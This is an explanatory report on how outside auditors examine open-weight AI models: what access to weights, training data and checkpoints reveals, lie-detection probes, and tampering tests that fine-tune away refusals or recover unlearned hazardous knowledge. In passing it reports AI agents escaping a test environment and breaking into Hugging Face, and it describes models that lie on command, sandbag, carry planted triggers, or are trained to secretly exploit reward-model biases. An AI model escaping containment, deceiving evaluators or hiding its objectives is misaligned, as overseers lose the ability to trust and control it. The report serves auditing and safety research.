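# External audits of open foundation models and auditors' access to what they need

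## What is an open foundation model, and what does an external audit of one examine?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt for many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, but others work with images, video and sound. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others let anyone download the model itself, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and OpenAI with gpt-oss. People usually call a downloadable model "open", although these releases differ a great deal in what else they include.

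In an external audit, people outside the developer check a model, or claims about it, against stated criteria. How much they can establish depends on which parts of the model they can examine, how much of the record of its development they can see, and whether they get access to either before the public does.

### Weights, training data and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a piece of text into a probability for every possible next word. The model's architecture is the design of this chain. Its weights are the numbers in the chain that training adjusts, and a model with "70B" in its name has about 70 billion of them.

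The weights start out random, and the model's output is gibberish. The developer's training program then feeds in the training data, which for a large model runs to trillions of words and word fragments. The program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the word that actually comes next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large training run can take months, and the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

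After this main stage, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on new, much smaller datasets, such as examples of good answers to questions and refusals of harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model again on data they choose. A version modified in this way is called a derivative.

### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most leading models labelled "open source" are only open-weight, because their releases leave out the datasets and the training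 pipeline.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) defines degrees of openness by dividing the products of model development into 17 components and sorting releases into three classes. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, turned the scheme into formal requirements in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a "model card" on the model's uses and limits, and a "data card" that summarises the training data. Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the training datasets, the code used to clean them, and checkpoints and log files from key stages of training. LF AI & Data lists end-to-end auditing among the uses of a release only for Class I. White and colleagues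 concede that a Class III release is not transparent enough to confirm everything its producer claims.

They also distinguish completeness (which components are available) from openness (whether the licences let people freely use, change and share them). BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, does not count as open in their scheme because its licence restricts some uses. A restrictive licence is less of a problem for an auditor than a missing dataset, because the files it covers are still available to inspect.

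The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release the weights, the complete training code and "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always require the data itself. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data that they may lawfully pass on and say where to find public or purchasable data, but they need only describe data that they cannot share, such as personal information. The organisation argues that a stricter rule would shut open source AI out of fields like medicine and confine it to a tiny niche. Critics reply that anything less than full data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security.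 The critics seem right about audits. A description of patient records may help an auditor to guess at biases, but the auditor would need to search the records themselves to see whether the model is repeating a real patient's notes.

When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2 were among those that passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible licences or both. The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications.

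Neither scheme has settled what counts as open. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) described the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved, found that the Open Source AI Definition had not gained support, and judged that measuring openness component by component was likely the better approach. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* also argues against treating openness as a yes-or-no property. The component approach is more useful for audits because a model can be labelled "open source AI" and still lack a file that an auditor needs.

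### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit may include evaluations, but it compares the results with a claim or a standard, and it often looks beyond the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Suppose a developer states that it removed texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data. An evaluation can measure how much the finished model knows about pathogens. An audit of the statement would also examine the filtering code and the dataset to check whether the texts were removed and which ones the filter missed.

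An audit's conclusion depends on its criteria as much as its measurements. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates and concluded that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer, working from the same underlying data, answered that the tool's scores were equally well calibrated across groups, which is another accepted meaning of fairness.

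Developers test their own models with better access than anyone else has, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough. Developers cannot foresee every outside risk of their models, and their commercial interest in releasing them can pressure safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. Outside testers have also proved useful in practice. Government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers dealt with them before launch.

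External auditors are not necessarily well informed, though. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

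Brundage and colleagues wrote their audit framework for closed-weight models and say that only part of it carries over to open ones. One difference is what the audit examines. An audit of a commercial chatbot can reasonably cover the whole product, including the filters that screen requests and replies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone who downloads a model can switch such filters off. That person can then fine-tune away the model's refusals too. An audit of an open model therefore has to consider both how the model behaves as released and what the weights make possible without the developer's safeguards.

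### What each kind of access allows

Most discussions of auditors' access use terms from software testing that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to run a set of test questions or try prompts that might get the model past its refusals. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of output words. The auditor can then alter a prompt bit by bit and keep every change that makes a forbidden answer more likely, well before that answer appears.

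White-box access means full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, including the ability to train it further. An auditor with this access can fine-tune the model on new examples to find out whether a capability it seems to lack is only dormant. Separately, "outside-the-box" access, as the 2024 paper calls it, covers development information: training data, code, documentation and internal test results. With the training data, an auditor can check whether it included a benchmark's questions, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

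The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Goyal and colleagues divide access to a model into a series of levels, starting with its output, then word probabilities, then the network's layers one at a time. In their experiments, the value of each level depended on the task. More queries and computing power did the most to improve estimates of how differently a classifier treated two groups, but deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

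Authors also disagree about whether white-box access includes access to the training data. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes it, while the 2024 definitions treat it separately. Everybody has white-box access to a typical open-weight model under the 2024 definitions, but nobody outside the developer has it under the glossary's. The narrower 2024 sense suits this subject better because it separates what anyone can download from what the developer may still withhold.

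An open-weight release, which is open in the narrower sense, changes who usually has which level of access to a model. Vadlamani and colleagues list white-box access as typical for a developer's own teams, grey-box access for trusted third-party auditors, and black-box access for outside researchers, civil society and users. Regulators fall somewhere between grey-box and white-box access. Once the weights are public, a university group with enough hardware can study the model's internals as closely as the developer's staff can, but it gains no further access to the training data.

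### The components of a release

The table compares a typical open-weight release with a fully open one. The open-weight entries are based on White and colleagues and on the Open Source Initiative's comparison in an article on open weights. The fully open entries are based on Class I of the Model Openness Framework, and notes show where the Open Source AI Definition is less strict.

| Component | In an open-weight release? | In a fully open release? | Question it helps an auditor answer |
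|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually | Yes | How does the network work, and where can an auditor probe it? |
| Final weights | Always | Yes | What can the model do, as released and after modification? |
| Model card and technical report | Usually, with little on data and fine-tuning | Yes | What exactly does the developer claim? |
| Evaluation results | Often, but hard to reproduce | Yes | Which scores should an independent test match? |
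| Evaluation code and data | Often missing | Yes | Does a rerun give the same scores? |
| Training and fine-tuning code | Rarely | Yes | Did the developer train the model in the way it describes? |
| Training data | Rarely | Yes; under the Open Source AI Definition a description can replace unshareable data | Did the model train on test questions, private records or dangerous material? |
| Data-processing code | Rarely | Yes | What did the developer filter out, and by what rule? |
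| Intermediate checkpoints | Rarely | Yes; optional under the Open Source AI Definition | At what point in training did a behaviour appear? |
| Training logs | Rarely | Yes | Did anything unusual happen during the run? |
| Internal risk assessments | At the developer's choice | At the developer's choice; neither standard lists them | What did the developer know when it decided to release? |

With only the weights, an auditor can run a wide range of tests on the model as it stands, but most questions about where a behaviour came from, or whether a developer's account of its methods is true, require items further down the table. The last row reflects that both standards were designed more for reuse and reproduction than for oversight. Even a fully open release may contain no record of why the developer thought it safe to publish.

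### Why timing matters

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model of ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation of the released update found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it and a hosting site could take it down, which would make the model harder to find, but neither could change or delete the copies people already had.

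There is little dispute that a release of model weights cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks after such a release as international and irreversible, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues call these releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A corrected version released later helps only the downstream users who choose to install it.

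An audit after publication can warn companies that are about to build on the model, give hosting sites grounds to remove a dangerous derivative, and inform the developer's next release, but it cannot inform the decision to publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators without access before release cannot detect dangerous capabilities in time, so developers may make worse deployment decisions. The developer of a closed model can partly make up for a late finding by restricting or withdrawing the service, but a developer cannot recall open weights after publishing them.

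Auditors of an open model can get white-box access without anyone's permission only after its weights are released, but their findings should inform the decision to release them. Before then, they need the developer's consent, just as auditors of closed models do. Early access also helps only if the auditors test what the public will later get, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the post-training methods or the form of release changes materially. They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of the order they favour. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then the company offered broader access through an online interface, and it published the full weights last.

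## What can auditors learn from the weights alone?

Auditors who download an open-weight model get white-box access to it, but researchers disagree about how much this adds to an audit. The debate goes back to 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access to examine a model rigorously. They reviewed other people's results but did not test how much each kind of access improves an audit. Other groups have since tested this, and their results support some parts of the argument better than others.

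### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper, every external audit of a leading proprietary model that they knew of had been black-box, apart from some limited documentation. They worried that regulators would come to accept this as the norm. Google had pushed in that direction in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

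Their main objection is that a limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Even if a thousand prompts fail to make a model give dangerous advice, the auditor still knows little about the prompts nobody tried. The result also depends on which prompts auditors consider relevant. A developer who finds out what is on the test can correct the answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

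Black-box auditors also see only the combined effect of a system's parts. When a chatbot declines a request, they cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. This matters for an open model because people who download it can leave the filter out. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the question, since language models' explanations of their answers tend not to match how they reached those answers.

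An auditor who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the output. The auditor can then work out which changes push the model towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. This works very well on models that process images but less smoothly on language models, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can. Even so, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising a prompt against an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

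Casper and colleagues conceded that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and that prompts written by people were among the best. Their case for white-box access to these models therefore depends heavily on the other two uses of the weights, studying a model's internal activity and fine-tuning it.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every word, transforms it and passes the result to the next. These numbers are the model's activations, and an auditor who has the weights can run the model and record them at any layer.

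Activations are hard to read directly, so auditors often train a detector, called a probe, on them. To build a lie detector, for example, an auditor collects replies known to be honest or false, records the activations behind each one, and trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. The auditor then tests the detector on replies it has not seen.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can compare sample answers to see whether a model changes them to suit conservative or liberal users. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether a detector can identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If it cannot, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers.

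This is a good argument in principle, but it depends on the quality of the detector. A weak detector may miss information that is there. Finding the information also does not prove that the model uses it. The auditor would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers change. The 2024 paper acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and still under development.

There is better evidence that researchers use this access when they have it. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, compared 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. The work on closed models was almost entirely prompting. The papers that needed weights included work on model internals, customised fine-tuning, compression and model merging. The comparison shows what kinds of work weights make possible, but it cannot show how often an audit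 needs them, because Miller and colleagues chose the first group of papers for needing weights.

### How much does internal access improve an audit?

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues directly measured the value of access for three audit tasks. They varied three resources together: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a detector the auditor could train. For each combination they trained detectors and tested them on new cases. The results show which resource improves an audit most and whether more of one can make up for less of another.

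| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Detector size, in parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger detector |
| Detect that a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
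| Detect that a language model's reply is a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

The first task is a simple fairness audit, and internal access helped little with it. Larger detectors reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Black-box auditors can already see those outputs, and their main problem is collecting enough of them.

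The manipulation task gave nearly the opposite result. In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query, runs the model on a similar input that produces the opposite prediction, and reports that result as the answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the detector always rates the manipulated response as more suspicious.

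Detectors given only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. On average, the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. A developer could try to fake the activations as well, but faking several consistent layers is harder than faking a single prediction.

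The third task used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and existing transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true. A hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detectors were given the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

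The detectors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer. Access to one layer therefore raised the score slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when there were 3,000 transcripts.

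These averages hide large differences between the models. With only the text of the replies, the detectors scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full internal access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, where the deeper layers also continued to help. A regulator who based auditors' access requirements on tests of Gemma could set them too low for Mistral.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the maximum amount of data, they averaged 0.99 on the original kind and 0.67 on new ones. The new lies included pretending not to know an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose, and false claims that a model made about itself in a game. In a third kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On that kind, detectors with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on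 Mistral, which is no better than chance.

Extra data did not solve this problem, and it slightly lowered average scores on new kinds of lies when the detectors had access to internal layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the game, where a hidden instruction can also tell the model to lie. An auditor who downloads an open model gets access to its internal layers, but labelled examples of the right kind of lie may be very hard to find. Auditors would worry most about lies that nobody asked for, and a detector trained only on lies told on command may not recognise them.

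The experiments have several limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny networks with five numbers as input and three internal layers, trained on synthetic data. The plots of trade-offs between resources show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by performance on the test data, so they overstate how well a detector typically performs. However, a better method might get more out of the same resources. The paper uses "compute" to mean the size of the detector, which has little to do with the hardware needed to run a large model.

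The results support a narrower claim than the 2024 paper's title suggests, since black-box access with plenty of queries may be enough for a simple fairness audit. Goyal and colleagues did not let auditors fine-tune the audited model, although fine-tuning access was another major part of the 2024 paper's argument.

### Running the model independently

The manipulation task assumes that the developer runs the model and reports the results. An auditor who downloads the weights can produce the predictions and activations on their own computer, so the developer cannot substitute an answer or serve auditors a better-behaved model than it serves everyone else.

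Auditors who have the weights must still take some things on trust. Developers often also offer an open model through their own chatbot or online interface, and that version may have different weights, extra instructions or filters. An audit of the downloaded files establishes only how the downloaded model behaves. To make claims about the online service too, auditors need someone to confirm that it uses the same files and explain what the developer has added.

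A downloaded model also stays the same. Miller and colleagues point out that developers of closed models retire old versions, after which nobody can replicate research that used them. With an open model, a second auditor can rerun the first auditor's tests years later if someone has kept the exact weights, test questions and settings. The developer can also rerun the tests before disputing a finding. Auditors can apply a new method to an old model too, which helps them tell whether a surprising result comes from a change in the model or in the test.

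### Tampering evaluations

In a tampering evaluation, testers modify a model before they test it. They may fine-tune it, edit its weights directly or disturb its activations while it runs. They do this to estimate the worst that downstream users could get from the model, including users who deliberately remove its safeguards. For a closed model, this is mostly an indirect way to look for hidden weaknesses, but for an open model it imitates what anyone who downloads it can do.

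Developers have been slow to adopt these tests. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warned that without such tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well on standard evaluations but quickly fail when someone modifies the model.

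Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared tampering with prompting on 65 models. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model further to try to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model from another group. They then tested the models with five methods that search for effective prompts and six kinds of tampering.

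They measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores about 0.25. They also gave each model an unlearning score, which rewards the loss of dangerous knowledge and penalises the loss of general ability:

Unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original biology score − score from guessing)

A method called Representation Rerouting lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44, and lowered general ability by about 0.01. Its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or about 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The table shows results for the original model and the best checkpoint from four of the eight methods.

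| Model | Biology score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

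An auditor who could only send prompts to the Representation Rerouting model would probably have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was gone, but tampering brought nearly all of it back. The one method that resisted tampering well, Tamper Attack Resistance, had badly damaged the model, which often struggled to write fluent text. Che and colleagues therefore considered the method's resistance unremarkable.

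The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. That is probably too little to teach a model the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The 2024 paper had predicted that fine-tuning would uncover this kind of dormant capability.

Tampering results also helped estimate how much knowledge prompts the experimenters had not used could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private set of prompt attacks that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models. The developer of a closed model could therefore use tampering to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. The evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests,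 because all 65 descend from the same 8-billion-parameter model and many are checkpoints from the same training run.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing variants of the same Llama model, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. All of the refusal training was vulnerable to tampering. Fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of one kind of attack predicts that of the other.

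The unlearning experiments tested attempts to remove knowledge, but most developers rely mainly on training a model to refuse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied what happens when someone undoes that training. They define a model's "effective dangerous capability" as the share of dangerous knowledge questions it gets right multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the change in this number when someone removes the safeguards. A model that answers 85% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of the requests scores about 0.04. If tampering raises its compliance to 95%, it scores about 0.81, although its knowledge has not changed.

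The toolkit measures how often models comply with 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It measures knowledge using nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless enough for models not to refuse. In a case study on biology, Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

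Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones had more knowledge but still refused. Once the safeguards were gone, the larger models were clearly more capable, so the safety gap grew with model size. Tests of the released versions alone would have missed this trend. The Qwen 2.5 family showed a similar pattern.

The product of the two percentages is only a rough proxy for danger. The toolkit can overstate the risk, because a model may do well on harmless multiple-choice questions and still give poor practical help with a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues write that they know of no benchmark with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, and that publishing one could be a security risk. Better measurements may therefore have to come from auditors who can keep their questions private.

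Tampering can also damage a model so badly that its willingness to help hardly matters. In an extreme case from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers chose the attack settings only to maximise harmful answers. Their main results therefore include only modified models that lost no more than a tenth of their original score on that test.

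Even with this rule, all 21 open-weight models in the study became highly compliant with harmful requests under at least one of nine kinds of tampering. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and every model scored above 0.74 under the tampering that affected it most. Five of the models had defences designed to make their safeguards harder to remove. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model for ordinary business could weaken its safeguards by accident.

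One carefully tuned defence reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but no defence in that comparison kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version. An auditor who reports that a model "resists tampering" should therefore say how strong the attack was and how widely the testers searched for better settings. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps. When other researchers attack those defences, the best have lasted only a few hundred steps.

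Tampering evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may find a stronger modification later. Most published tests focus on fine-tuning, but people who download a model can also merge it with others, compress it or connect it to outside tools. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned very little about biological threats in training could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. There is also no agreed way to measure how much effort an attack takes. Even if a model resists thousands of training steps, running that many might take an attacker only a few minutes and some tens of dollars.

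### The cost of running a large open model

An open model's weights are free to download, but running the model may be expensive. To run it at a practical speed, an auditor normally has to fit all the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Their total size is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and compression can reduce this to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of precision.

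At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters occupy 1.4 terabytes. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, an auditor needs at least eight to hold the weights (1,400 ÷ 192 ≈ 7.3). Eight accelerators have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which leaves 136 gigabytes for the model's activations and a record of the text in every conversation it is processing. At 16 bits per parameter, the same weights would occupy 5.6 terabytes and need at least 30 accelerators.

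Tampering evaluations can require much more memory. Full fine-tuning usually takes several times as much as running the model, because the training program stores additional numbers for every weight. Some methods need less because they train only a small set of added weights, but the original model still has to fit in memory.

The Safety Gap Toolkit ran into this limit with a much smaller model. It can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, on a server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators. Llama 3.1 405B was too large, so Dombrowski and colleagues wrote separate code to fine-tune a version compressed to 8 bits. They could not apply their other method of removing safeguards to that version.

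Compressing a model saves money but can change an audit's findings. Earlier research has found that compression can weaken a model's safeguards or bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, so a compressed copy may behave differently from the original. It would be sensible for auditors who test a compressed copy to repeat a sample of the tests at the original precision and report which version produced each result.

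Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues examined had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could probably run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. University researchers, who contributed to nearly 90% of the open-model papers in the sample, can often run models of this size. The organisations most able to regularly run a model with trillions of parameters are large AI companies, cloud providers, government institutes and a few well-funded universities and non-profits. A smaller group could rent a suitable server for a short test, but a thorough audit may need it for much longer.

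Tampering evaluations are often expensive because they require many runs. In their main experiment, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each combination, for a total of 7,560 trials. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but the team still relied on computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. For models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, they tried only one or two kinds of attack, with 30 settings each. Such costs can mean that the largest models, which are often the most capable, are tested least thoroughly.

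Auditors who cannot afford the hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open model for them. This is often enough for ordinary prompting, but the host might not let them record activations or modify the weights. They also have to trust that the host is running the original model rather than a compressed or altered version.

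## What do auditors miss when training data, code and checkpoints are withheld?

Auditors can run and modify an open-weight model to see what it does, but the weights contain no readable record of how it learned to behave that way. How much auditors miss without the training data, code and checkpoints depends on what they are looking for. Since 2025, several groups have studied this by hiding a flaw in a model and testing which tools and materials help auditors find it.

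### Risks that are hard to detect from the weights

Auditors often want the training data so they can check whether it included the questions of a public test. Those who have only the weights must rely on indirect signs, such as a lower score on a reworded version of the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

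Planted triggers are rarer but potentially more serious. Someone who gets text into the training data can teach a model to misbehave only when a certain phrase or situation comes up. Auditors who prompt the model will probably miss this unless they happen on the trigger, but a search of the data may turn up the examples that taught it. Without the data, auditors also find it hard to rule out unlawful and private material. If a model recites a patient's record, the auditor knows the record was in the data, but failure to recite it is only weak evidence that it wasn't. LAION-5B, a collection of links to images that developers had used to train image generators, was public, so David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it, and in 2023 he found child sexual abuse material through it.

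Training data can also establish why a model misbehaves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The model's internal activity suggested that it represented the user as a non-native speaker. Anthropic's researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. Outsiders with the weights of such a model but not its training data could have examined the internal activity, but they could not have found the faulty examples.

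Without the code, auditors may see a bug's effects but be unable to find the bug. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, audited GridSFM-Open, an open-weight model that predicts how to run an electricity grid. They described the same grid in different ways, for instance by renumbering its connection points, and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. Overall, the model was consistent under only one of 13 kinds of change. Untrained copies with random weights gave the same pattern of passes and failures, which suggests the inconsistency came from the model's design rather than from anything it had learned.

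Peng and Jagadeesan Nair then read the code that prepares the input and found an indexing bug and three other questionable choices. When they replaced the affected values in one test case, a measure of the inconsistency fell from about 30 to 0.00005, although they have not tested a repaired model. They could do this because the developer had published the code. Auditors might be unable to explain a language model's behaviour if it came from a similar mistake in the unpublished code that prepared the training data.

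Earlier checkpoints would let auditors find out when a behaviour appeared. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, wanted to study how a model changes as its developer trains it to follow instructions, but found that checkpoints from this stage are rarely available for the best open-weight models. They built substitutes by blending the weights from before and after:

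Blended weights = original weights + λ × (instruction-tuned weights − original weights)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, setting it to 1 gives the instruction-tuned one, and values in between give blends of the two. The researchers tried these intermediate values on 18 models. Auditors can do the same whenever a developer publishes both versions. However, the blends are not actual checkpoints from the training run, so auditors cannot use them to tell which batch of data came just before a change.

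An earlier version of a model also helps auditors detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. To imitate external evaluators, the auditing team worked without the training data. It was also not allowed to work out which original model each model came from, because comparing the two could have exposed the drop in performance.

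Internal test results help auditors judge whether a safety claim has enough support. Auditors of an open model can rerun a test that the developer has described in full, but they cannot know about a worrying result that the developer left out. They also often lack the detail they need to rerun published tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but explain little about their methods. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

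A developer's safety figures may also depend on the filters in its own service. If the developer reports that its chatbot refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons, auditors can test how often the downloaded model refuses them, but cannot confirm the reported figure without the filters.

### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on what auditors can find with different materials. Anthropic gave a version of Claude a secret aim and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model. The aim concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers.

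Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, to give the model its aim, its developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

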